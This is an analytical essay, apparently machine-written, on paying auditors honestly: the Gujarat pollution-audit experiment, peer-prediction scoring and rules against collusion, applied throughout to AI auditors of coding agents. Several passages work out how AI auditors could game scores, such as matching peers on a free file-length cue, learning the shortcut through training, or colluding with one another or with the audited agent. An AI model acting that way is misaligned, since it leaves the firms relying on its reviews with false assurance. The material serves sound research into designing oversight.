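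Ignoring the cost of writing the claims, an agent can't expect to profit from lying if the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). In the main comparison, the Risk Manager checked 30% of proposals, so the chance of detection was at most 0.30.

| Payoffs | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved proposals that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1, L = 2 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 0.67 | 0.4% |
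| V = 1, L = 4 | 0.20 | 0.0% |

Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rates of bad approvals to deterrence. But in the first two rows, checks were too rare to deter a Trader that maximised its payoff, and bad approvals were almost as rare as in the third. So GPT-4.1 probably wasn't maximising the payoffs in its prompt. Structured claims made a much larger difference than checks did. The approval rate for compliant proposals close to the limits was above 96% with the claims, even when the Risk Manager checked nothing, and at most about 9% without them.

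They also report that checking one randomly chosen claim was as safe as checking all four, with bad approval rates of 0.6% and 1.0% respectively. But 26% of the four-claim checks found a problem, and none of the one-claim checks did. If a quarter of the proposals contained at least one false claim, a claim picked at random should have been false at least 6% of the time. Either the Trader's claims changed when the Risk Manager checked fewer of them, or the one-claim check couldn't detect the problems that the full check found. The experiment used one model in one-off encounters, so it doesn't test how an agent would behave after being trained with a penalty for failed checks.

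## A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The experiment covered 473 industrial plants, most of them textile factories. Random checks affected the income of real auditing firms, whereas the GPT-4.1 agents in Bańka and Chudziak's test only read about their payoffs in a prompt.

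Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that are likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could decertify an auditor for false reports, but its review was mostly a formality. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid only about 24,000 (roughly $500) per audit, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

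The experiment left 240 plants in this system as a control group. For the other 233, the treatment group, it changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small margin.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the rate, but nobody announced these *back-checks* in advance.
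4. In the second year, 2010, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. Those plants' auditors didn't expect this, and the results didn't affect their pay, so these checks show how auditors reported under the ordinary system.

### The pay formula

For each pollutant, the formula takes the gap between the two readings:

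gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings.

The accuracy index averages the gaps between an auditor's readings and the back-checks for six water measures, does the same for three air pollutants, and takes the mean of the two averages. An index of 0 means that the auditor's readings matched the back-checks on average, and −1 means that they were one standard deviation too low. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

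Positive and negative gaps cancel, so an auditor can hide heavy pollution at one plant by overstating pollution at a clean one. It can also offset errors across pollutants. Each air reading counts twice as much as a water reading, so overstating one air pollutant by one standard deviation cancels understating two water measures by one standard deviation each. Even an auditor that visited no plants and reported the typical level of each pollutant for every plant would have an expected index of zero. The formula mainly rewards being right on average, though an honest auditor would still tend to finish closer to zero because its gaps vary less.

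This weakness may have mattered little in Gujarat because auditors' errors ran mostly in one direction. A signed average detects a shared direction well, since chance errors tend to cancel. Averaging the squared gaps would be safer. As with the Brier score, an auditor would do best by reporting the mean value it expects the back-check to find. Averaging absolute gaps would instead reward reporting the median, which is usually lower than the mean when a few readings are extremely high.

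If the pay bands depend on rank, half the auditors earn the top rate even when everyone under-reports, and a quarter earn the lowest rate even when everyone is honest. An auditor's pay depends on what the others do, so honesty isn't a dominant strategy. Pay jumps by 12,500 rupees at the middle of the ranking but doesn't change within a band, so an auditor sure of its place in the top half gains nothing from further accuracy. Ranking does give the principal a predictable budget. A footnote suggests that the cut-offs may have come from the first year's results, in which case auditors faced fixed targets and weren't competing with one another.

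Pollution changes from day to day, and the typical back-check came ten days after the audit, so an honest auditor's readings could differ from the back-check by chance. These random differences don't shift the auditor's expected index, but they do affect its rank. In 2010, 27 firms carried out the 164 audits that treatment plants submitted, with three visits per audit. At a 20% back-check rate, that is about four checked visits per firm. Suppose chance alone gives each firm's index a standard deviation of 0.25. An auditor that under-reports by 0.30, the average in the control group, would then have an index closer to zero than an honest auditor's about a third of the time.

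Some differences between auditors' reports and back-checks may not be random. Plants arranged the dates of audit visits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls on those days. An honest auditor would then report less pollution than an unannounced back-check found. The auditor could raise its index by reporting more pollution than it had measured. This breaks the assumption that the measured outcome is unbiased.

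Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, but the bonus for the top band was only 17,500 rupees more than for the bottom band. An auditor that cared only about that year's fees would have earned more by inventing its readings, even if this guaranteed it the bottom band. If the auditors did start measuring, something else must have motivated them too, such as the fear of losing their certification or future work.

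### Reports under the two systems

In the control group, back-checks found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while auditors reported about 85%. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference of 29 percentage points as false reports of compliance. The pattern is clearest for soot and dust from chimneys (suspended particulate matter). Auditors reported 73% of these readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, which suggests that many filled in a passing number without measuring.

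| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The treatment thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and closed about 70% of the average gap. Some false reporting continued, since treatment auditors still placed far too many particulate readings just below the limit. In a 2012 draft of the article, Duflo and colleagues also reported that auditors misreported most about the pollutants for which the regulator was most likely to punish a plant, and that this pattern persisted under the treatment.

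The difference in reporting is unlikely to be due to better auditors signing up for the treatment, because it also appears within firms. In 2010, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked in both groups, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. Actual pollution levels can't easily explain this gap, because the treatment plants were, if anything, cleaner. The comparison is also evidence against higher income, or simply taking part in a study, having made firms more careful in general, since either should have affected their work in both groups.

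The within-firm evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues compare reports with back-checks, because they have far fewer such pairs. In this comparison, the treatment raises reports relative to back-checks by 0.15 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). About three in ten plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could also distort the comparison. Their *Online Appendix* (2013) reweights the data to allow for this and estimates a within-firm effect of 0.07 (standard error 0.13). The case that the same firms became more honest therefore rests mainly on the large drop in reported compliance.

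Plants in the treatment group also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate also depends on a few very dirty control plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

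### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show what any one part would have done alone. The sample was too small to test the parts separately. The second-year bonus is a partial exception because it started later than the rest. During 2009, auditors reported declining pollution at the treatment group's plants. When the bonus began at the start of 2010, reported pollution there jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group, after allowing for a separate trend in each group.

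Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus improved accuracy. This is plausible, but the timing is the only evidence that the bonus was responsible. There were no back-checks of control plants before late 2010, so the comparison uses what auditors reported rather than how accurate those reports were. At the turn of the year, the researchers also reassigned plants to auditors, and auditors learned how the formula had scored their first-year reports. Either change could have contributed to the jump.

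According to the *Online Appendix*, auditors at control plants that had already been back-checked elsewhere reported readings 0.18 standard deviations higher, relative to the true level, than auditors that hadn't. Duflo and colleagues suggest that these auditors had begun to expect back-checks at control plants too. Experience with back-checks was not randomly assigned among the control plants, so the two groups of auditors may have differed in other ways.

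Duflo and colleagues call the parts complementary because each covers a weakness in another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still sell a favourable report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, and occasional back-checks would have to outweigh that incentive. Random assignment removes the incentive, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements still has a reason to skip them.

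In their 2013 report to 3ie, a funder of the study, the researchers give two reasons for preferring moderate checking to rare checks with huge penalties. Indian law limits the penalties a regulator can impose, and bribing the checker becomes cheaper and more worthwhile when only a few checks determine what happens to an auditor. The back-checks cost about $180 per plant per year.

### Later reforms and a related test in Italy

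Duflo and colleagues recommended random assignment, back-checks and fixed payments to the regulator, but left out the accuracy bonus. Gujarat revised its audit scheme in 2015, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that has since assigned auditors at random across the state. J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, gives no figures on the accuracy of reports under the new scheme, so its account doesn't show whether the improvement lasted. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the national rules India adopted in August 2025 for environmental audits also assign auditors at random.

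The closest later test of random assignment without the other changes made in Gujarat was in Italian local government. Mayors used to choose the auditors who reviewed their municipal budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when the current auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that switched early with those that switched later. Budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax.

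The reform also cut the share of auditors serving a second term from 57% to 1%. The effects were larger where the outgoing auditor had still been eligible for another term, which fits the idea that hope of rehiring makes auditors lenient. In a newer summary, Vannutelli reports larger effects for auditors with more expertise and suggests there may be a trade-off between avoiding bias and having a well-informed auditor. The study measures budgets, not the accuracy of reports, so it supports the Gujarat findings only indirectly.

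### What carries over to AI auditors

The clearest lesson for AI auditing is that the audited party shouldn't choose or reward its auditor. A team judged by how many of its coding agent's changes pass review shouldn't pick the reviewer or decide which reviewer gets more work. Random assignment helps only if the candidates differ, because choosing at random among copies of one model won't catch faults that all the copies miss. The auditor also needs enough computing time to do the inspection, just as Gujarat's auditors needed a fee that covered laboratory tests.

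AI auditors would make it easier to find out which parts of the package matter. A firm could run copies of one auditor on the same code changes under all 16 combinations of the four parts. If the pay works through training, the firm would have to train a separate copy under each combination.

An auditing firm may report honestly to protect its future income, and the small size of the bonus in Gujarat suggests that this incentive mattered there. A model trained on the score of each report may have no such incentive, so the score itself has to make inspection worthwhile.

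The pay formula would also be a poor training reward. In the running example, an auditor that reports 0.10 on every change has an average signed gap of zero, the same as the careful auditor that picks out suspicious changes. If the two reviewed separate sets of changes and the firm ranked them by distance from zero, the auditor that always reports 0.10 would rank higher about 45% of the time. Training could easily produce this shortcut because it requires no inspection. Basing the reward on the Brier score instead removes the problem and needs no extra measurements.

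## Scoring auditors against one another

A firm sometimes has few or no measured outcomes, because faults can take years to surface and some qualities, such as whether code is easy to maintain, have no test. The firm can still have two auditors read the same change and pay each according to how its report relates to the other's. Economists call this *peer prediction*. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005, and most later work concerns crowdsourced labelling and students who grade one another.

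### Paying for agreement

For simplicity, suppose each auditor reports "fault" or "pass" instead of a probability. As before, 10% of changes are faulty. An auditor that inspects a change reports correctly 95% of the time, and the two auditors' mistakes are independent. Two honest auditors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If the firm pays 1 for every match, each earns 0.905 per change on average. If both report "pass" on everything, each earns 1 per change and saves the cost of inspecting.

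Honesty isn't an equilibrium when auditors are less accurate. If an auditor that is right 95% of the time thinks it has found a fault, an honest partner will also flag the change with probability 0.66. Below 90% accuracy, most flags are false alarms, so the partner is more likely to report "pass". An auditor that thinks it has found a fault then earns more by reporting "pass" too.

Changing the payments for matches and mismatches doesn't solve the problem. Jurca and Faltings showed in 2005 that with two agents, one task and a yes-or-no answer, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more (recounted in Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2016). Miller and colleagues' original method also requires the designer to know how the agents' findings are correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer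 Prediction* (2025) describes avoiding this requirement by asking the agents themselves about the correlation or by giving each agent several similar tasks.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several tasks. In its simplest form, their rule works like this:

1. Both auditors read change A. One also reads change B and the other also reads change C. Neither knows which change they share.
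2. The firm pays each auditor 1 if their reports on A match.
3. It subtracts 1 if the first auditor's report on B matches the second auditor's report on C.

The subtraction removes agreement that comes only from the auditors' reporting habits. Honest auditors flag 14% of changes, so their reports on two different changes match with probability 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.759. Each therefore earns 0.905 − 0.759 = 0.146 on average. If both always report "pass", their reports always match, whether on the same change or on different ones, and they earn nothing.

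In fact, an auditor that reports without looking earns zero on average whatever its partner does, because its reports match the partner's equally often on shared and on different changes. With accuracy p and fault rate b, an honest pair earns

2(2p − 1)² × b(1 − b)

each. (The closed form printed in the paper omits the factor of 2.) To cover an inspection cost of c, the firm must multiply this score by about 7c at a 10% fault rate and 62c at a 1% rate. Rare faults therefore weaken the incentive to inspect, just as they do when the firm scores reports against tests.

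Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium when pay is scaled to cover the effort, and that no other equilibrium pays any agent more. This holds even if agents differ in ability or use different strategies on different tasks. The proof assumes that tasks look alike in advance, that agents do better than guessing when they try, and that partners don't know each other's identity. In another equilibrium, both agents inspect and then report the opposite of what they found, which pays the same as honesty. Shnayder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the agents would have to coordinate and would earn nothing extra.

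Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that if each task has some chance, however small, of including a trusted agent that reports honestly, then honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the firm doesn't know who the trusted agent is. Lazy partners add nothing to an auditor's expected pay, so its best strategy depends on the chance of meeting the trusted agent. But the smaller that chance, the larger the payments must be to make inspection worthwhile.

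**More than two answers.** If auditors grade severity from 1 to 5, then when one gives a 2, the other is more likely than usual to give a 2 or a 3. Under exact matching, both can then gain by merging neighbouring grades, for instance by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students gave one another on 104 online-course questions. The condition that rules out such gains held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

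*Correlated Agreement* counts two reports as matching if their grades occur together more often than they would by chance. Under this rule, no pair of strategies pays more than both auditors reporting honestly, and reporting without looking at the task always pays less. If there are enough tasks, the firm can estimate from the reports which grades go together. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) builds on this rule for systems in which many participants train one model without pooling their data.

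### A worthless cue that pays better than inspection

All these guarantees assume that the only thing auditors can learn about a change is what a proper inspection finds. But both auditors can also see the file's length without effort. Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality and that both auditors flag every file longer than the median. They always agree on a shared change and agree on different changes half the time, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

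| What both auditors do | Agreement on the same change | Agreement on different changes | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report "pass" on everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inspect and report honestly | 0.905 | 0.759 | 0.146 |
| Flag the longest 14% of files | 1 | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| Flag the longer half of files | 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

Better inspection doesn't eliminate the gap in earnings, because at a 10% fault rate even auditors that never make a mistake earn only 0.18. The firm also can't rely on noticing an unusual number of flags, because auditors that flag the longest 14% of files flag exactly as often as honest ones and still earn more.

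Honest reporting is still an equilibrium, because an auditor that switches to basing its reports only on file length earns nothing if its partner is honest. But it is also an equilibrium for both auditors to base their reports on file length, and this pays more than three times as much as honesty, even before counting the effort saved. The auditors can reach this second equilibrium without any agreement if they both have the habit of relying on file length.

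Shnayder and colleagues recognise the problem and say it doesn't arise if inspection produces more correlation between reports, net of chance, than any other feature the auditors could use. This condition fails whenever both auditors can perfectly read a cue that splits the files evenly, unless inspection is also perfect and half the changes are faulty.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that no *universal* rule removes the problem in every setting. A universal rule works for three or more agents and doesn't require the designer to know how honest findings are distributed. If such a rule can elicit two patterns of findings honestly, X and Y, and X pays every agent at least as much as Y, then the problem arises in a setting where inspection produces Y and a free cue produces X. Because payments depend only on the reports,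 agents earn at least as much from reporting the cue as from inspecting, and strictly more after subtracting the cost of inspection.

The theorem shows only that every universal rule fails in some setting, so a rule may still work in others. It also doesn't cover a designer who knows a lot about honest findings, though the table shows that knowing how often honest auditors raise a flag isn't enough.

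### Do spot checks need help from peers?

A firm that can test some changes could combine the two methods by scoring an auditor against the test when there is one and against a peer when there isn't. Or it could drop the peer score and pay a flat amount for every untested report. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking because they think it would waste too much effort at the necessary scale. Gao and colleagues conclude the opposite, and prove it for a large class of hybrids.

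Gao and colleagues' comparison requires that, if inspecting took no effort and the firm tested nothing, an equilibrium in which everyone reports from the low-effort cue would exist and pay more than the honest one. Under that condition, the hybrid needs at least as high a check probability to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium as flat pay needs to make it a dominant strategy. Flat pay therefore gives a stronger guarantee with no more tests. They show that every universal peer rule they knew of meets the condition when agents share an effortless, evenly distributed cue, with a mild restriction on rules that also require agents to predict others' reports.

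The proof considers the two ways a hybrid could make honesty the best-paid equilibrium:

- It could break the cue equilibrium by making one auditor want to leave it. Checks then have to cover the cost of inspecting and also the peer payments the auditor loses by no longer matching the others.
- It could leave the cue equilibrium in place but make it pay less than honesty. Checks then have to cover the cost of inspecting and also the extra peer pay that the cue brings.

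With flat pay, checks have to cover only the cost of inspecting.

In the running example, suppose the tests are perfect and the firm scores a tested report against the test result as it would against a peer's report, by agreement minus chance agreement. An honest auditor then earns 0.95 − 0.788 = 0.162 on average, and one that copies file length earns 0. If the firm multiplies all scores by 62c, an honest auditor earns about 10c per tested change. With flat pay for untested reports, inspection becomes worthwhile once the firm tests just over 10% of changes. In the hybrid, two auditors that copy file length earn 31c each for every untested change, while honest ones earn 9c. The firm must therefore test about 72% of changes before honesty pays better, assuming, as Gao and colleagues do, that an auditor bases its report on either inspection or file length, never a mixture. Reducing the peer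 payments lowers this figure towards 10% but never below it.

Gao and colleagues assume that the firm wants to minimise the number of tests and doesn't care how much it pays out. This assumption suits grades or training rewards better than money. They also cite conflicting results from experiments with people. In several studies participants reported honestly under peer prediction, but in another they settled on uninformative reports.

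### How much checking a peer rule is worth

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They measure a peer prediction rule by the share of tasks a firm would have to check to motivate the same effort for the same total pay. A rule with an equivalence of 0.5 motivates as much effort as checking half of all tasks.

In the simulation, 50 workers each labeled 50 items, with five workers per item and four possible labels. The accuracy of a worker making full effort came from real crowdsourcing data, and a worker making no effort guessed at random. Each worker earned a fixed amount for every other worker it outscored. Simple agreement was better at sustaining an effort level of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, than checking 60% of items, and Correlated Agreement was slightly less effective than checking 50%. The peer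 rules were not very effective at low effort, because a score based on careless peers is mostly noise.

These figures depend on two assumptions that favour peer rules. The simulated workers always report what they observed, so none of them can label everything the same way, and those who make no effort guess independently, with no shared cue. This explains why simple agreement, which rewards universal "pass" reports the most, outperformed the rule designed to prevent such reports.

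Xu and colleagues point to three assumptions made by Gao and colleagues. Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, although ranking agents often motivates them for less money. They hold the payment for a checked report fixed, although raising it would reduce the number of checks needed. They also assume that idle agents all see exactly the same cue. Raising the payment doesn't reverse the theorem, which holds for any given payment, so the dispute is largely about the cue. Xu and colleagues accept that cues that take little effort to read are common and could make for "a very strong critique". People who label chatbot answers, for example, can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

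One remedy, proposed by Kong and Schoenebeck, is to pay careful agents both to report their own findings and to predict what careless agents will say. This assumes that agents who make more effort can also see everything that less careful agents see.

### Tolerating a dishonest minority

Peer rules usually guarantee that honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, aim for a guarantee that still holds when a few verifiers collude or even lose money to cause harm, which computer scientists call *Byzantine robustness*. They study a blockchain network in which verifiers check other participants' computations and nobody is trusted to settle disputes.

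Their mechanism combines peer scoring with planted flags, which verifiers should find and report. A firm can score auditors directly against the faults it planted, but this network has no trusted party to do so, and it compares verifiers' reports with one another instead. The payments come from a table with one entry for each pair of reports, chosen so that, when the others are honest:

- a verifier that inspects and reports honestly makes a profit of at least δ after its costs;
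- a verifier that inspects and then misreports loses at least δ;
- a verifier that reports without inspecting loses at least δ.

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a table exists under mild conditions. Each verifier's pay is the average of its table entries against all the other verifiers, so a few dishonest ones can shift it only a little, by less than the margin δ. The best tables have wide margins and small payments.

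For example, suppose 10% of items contain a planted flag and an inspection always finds it. With δ = c, one workable payment table pays 2c when two reports match and deducts 28c when they don't. If one in 30 of the other verifiers falsely reports a flag on a clean item, an honest verifier's profit on that item falls to zero. If half the items contain flags, a deduction of 4c is enough, and the profit doesn't reach zero until one in six of the others lies. More frequent flags allow smaller deductions, so the mechanism can tolerate more false reports.

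The uninformative equilibrium still exists under either table. If all verifiers report "no flag" without looking, each earns 2c at no cost, twice the profit from honest work. The mechanism protects an honest majority from a dishonest minority, but it doesn't create that majority. The results are theoretical, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test them on language models.

### Peer prediction with language models

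Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, before and after it reads another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns

log Pr(other answer | this answer) − log Pr(other answer).

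An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what others will say. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. If all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest answers form an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff. A second theorem relaxes this assumption for large and diverse groups of models.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert had only 135 million parameters, and the scoring did not use an answer key. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

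Qiu and colleagues also tested how well scores distinguished honest copies of a model from copies told to deceive. A judge model did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer scores became more informative as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times. They explain that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads than a strong one, which can work out most of the answer by itself. A misleading answer therefore harms the weak expert's prediction more and gets a lower score.

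The trend isn't uniform across the experiments. In one comparison, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions when the participants had 3 billion parameters. But the figure was 81% for an expert with 7 billion and participants with 1.5 billion, and 44% for an expert with 3 billion and participants with 7 billion. The correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across mathematical topics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The participants in the deception tests were models from 2024 with at most 27 billion parameters, so applying the trend to current models is an extrapolation.

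Peer scores can also favour deception when many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. Scoring was more resistant to deception with a 360-million-parameter expert, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

None of these tests gave the participants an easy cue to exploit, although the formula rewards using one. In the running example, two honest auditors would each earn about 0.13 on average if the expert predicts perfectly, while two that copy the file-length cue would each earn 0.69. The equilibrium theorem excludes this case by assuming that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. The training experiment also gave the model little chance to discover a shared code, because Qiu and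 colleagues scored a fixed set of answers and then trained on them. An auditor that kept generating new reports and collecting peer scores would have many more chances.

### Whether AI auditors share cheap cues

Two copies of a model can compute the same surface features from the same file without communicating. Models from different developers have often learned from much of the same public text and code, so they may associate the same surface features with bad code. How much this matters depends mainly on how heavily the models rely on such features when training begins.

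Suppose each auditor independently uses file length for a random fraction x of its reports and inspects for the rest. Under the chance-corrected rule, its average pay is

(1 − x)² × 0.146 + x² × 0.5.

This falls until x reaches about 0.23 and then rises. Auditors that start below that point earn more by relying on the cue less, so training should push them towards inspection, while it should push those that start above it towards the cue. Two auditors that begin with nearly the same habits could therefore diverge, with one learning to inspect and the other to rely on the cue. Counting the cost of inspection lowers the turning point.

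Some evidence suggests that language-model auditors use cues of this kind. The auditor in *Audit Without Verification*, for instance, often followed another agent's false alarm. Two auditors that read the same record would see the same alarm and could agree about a defect that doesn't exist. That experiment didn't pay auditors for agreement, so it shows only an existing habit that a peer score could reinforce.

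Qiu and colleagues also tested whether honest answers score well only because they resemble one another. They repeated the deception test with participants from three model families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found a similar trend. Simple resemblance to the majority is therefore an unlikely explanation for their results, but the test doesn't measure how many superficial cues the families share.

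A firm can use a few hidden tests to check whether its auditors rely on shared cues. If two auditors are each 95% accurate and make independent mistakes, both will wrongly flag the same sound change only once in 400. In a random sample of 100 changes, 90 of them sound, the firm should expect no such case in most months. If both auditors flag the longer half of files, it should expect about 45. A high count doesn't prove laziness, because two careful auditors may misread the same difficult code, but in either case the peer score gives their agreement too much weight. The firm can also add blank lines to some files and see whether the reports change, which requires no hidden tests.

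## Collusion among auditors and with the agents they audit

Two auditors that rely on the same uninformative cue can produce matching reports without communicating. If they can also communicate and share their pay, they can profit from matching reports even when hidden tests score each report separately. The coding agent may also have an incentive to collude with an auditor, because it gains when the auditor overlooks its faults.

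### A sure gain from reporting the average

Suppose the firm tests a change and pays each of two auditors its own Brier score. One auditor believes the probability of a fault is 0.4 and the other believes it is 0.8.

| What they report | Total pay if there is a fault | Total pay if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.60 | 0.84 + 0.36 = 1.20 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28 |

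By both reporting 0.6, they gain 0.08 in total whatever the tests find. For n auditors with beliefs qᵢ and average belief m,

sum of (qᵢ − y)² = sum of (qᵢ − m)² + n(m − y)².

This follows from writing each qᵢ − y as (qᵢ − m) + (m − y), squaring it, and summing over the auditors. The cross terms cancel because the differences qᵢ − m add up to zero. The sum of (qᵢ − y)² is the total Brier penalty for honest reports, and n(m − y)² is the total penalty when everyone reports m. By all reporting m, the auditors therefore save the sum of (qᵢ − m)², which doesn't depend on y. The saving grows with the square of their disagreement, so beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 save nine times as much as beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6.

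Simon French pointed out this kind of gain in the 1980s. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call it *arbitrage* and prove that every strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event allows it. Each such score has a convex curve G, and a report r pays G′(r) more if there is a fault than if there isn't. The colluders choose a common report where the slope of G equals the average of its slopes at their beliefs. Their total pay then differs between the two outcomes by the same amount as under honest reporting, so they gain equally whether or not there is a fault. To calculate the gain, draw the tangent to G at each colluder's belief and add up how far the curve lies above these tangents at the common report. The total is positive whenever the colluders disagree. Under the log score, auditors with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 would both report about 0.62 and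 gain 0.184.

Neither auditor would do this alone, because each expects, by its own belief, to lose 0.04 by moving to 0.6 and gains only because the other moves too. They therefore need a way to share the total, such as a side payment or a common owner. Chun and Shachter describe an intermediary that collects forecasts and submits their average instead. It pays each forecaster what the original forecast would have earned and keeps the difference, and the forecasters needn't know. A vendor that supplies a firm with several AI auditors could do the same.

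If both auditors report 0.6, the firm doesn't learn that they disagreed, and so misses a reason to test the change or ask a third auditor. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, add that the principal can no longer give the more reliable expert more weight or track who is accurate. The principal may not even recover the average of the experts' estimates, because many joint reports guarantee the colluders a gain. In this example, any common report between about 0.553 and 0.632 guarantees one. Chun and Shachter note one case where collusion does no harm, when the score is quadratic, the colluders report their average and the principal wanted only that average.

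Matching reports can also result from honest discussion. If the two auditors started from the usual fault rate of 0.10 and found independent evidence, the first auditor's evidence multiplied the odds of a fault by 6 and the second's by 36. Pooling the evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 24:1, a probability of 0.96. Auditors can therefore give the firm a better report by sharing their evidence, but they lose information if they only average their conclusions.

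### Payment rules that prevent a sure gain

One response is to pay auditors relative to one another, for instance by subtracting the group's average score from each auditor's own. Chun and Shachter show that c colluders among n auditors keep a fraction 1 − c/n of their gain from colluding. Two colluders among four would keep half their gain, or 0.04, at the expense of the other two. If there are only two auditors, the firm can pay each one its own score minus the other's. Their combined pay is then always zero, so they cannot raise it by coordinating their reports.

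Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that any strictly proper rule could prevent sure gains by coalitions of every size. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues found one that does so if all reports stay at least ε away from 0 and 1 (*Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, 2020). With n auditors, its payment formula uses an exponent k greater than (n + 2)/(2ε). For five auditors reporting between 0.1 and 0.9, they estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³. The principal can scale the payments down, but auditors whose reports average about 0.5 then earn almost the same whatever they report. In the running example, where a careful auditor often reports 0.025, k would have to exceed 140.

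Freeman and colleagues also consider scores that are proper but not strictly proper. If each auditor's pay depends only on its own report and the outcome, auditors can collude for a sure gain if and only if the score offers more than two payment schedules. The kinked score offers only two, one on each side of the usual fault rate, so it rules out a sure gain. Moving a report across the kink raises pay under one outcome and lowers it under the other, while moving it within one side changes nothing. If the firm mixes in 5% of the Brier score to get finer reports, the auditors with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 can again collude for a sure gain, but of only 0.004.

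Another of their rules pays every auditor the score of the median report. Misreporting never helps an auditor and sometimes hurts it. But all auditors earn the same, so each has a reason to leave the inspection to the others.

Neyman and Roughgarden found the first strictly proper rule that prevents sure gains without restricting reports. Its simplest version pays each of m auditors

own Brier score − (m − 1)² × Brier score of the others' average report.

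The full rule adds a term for cases in which some auditors report exactly 0 or 1. To see why the simple version works, take three auditors, of whom two collude on reports r₁ and r₂ while the third reports t. The only part of the colluders' total pay that they can influence is

2(t − y)(r₁ + r₂).

The auditors gain nothing by replacing reports of 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.6 and 0.6, because the sum is still 1.2. Raising the sum increases their pay if there is no fault and reduces it if there is one.

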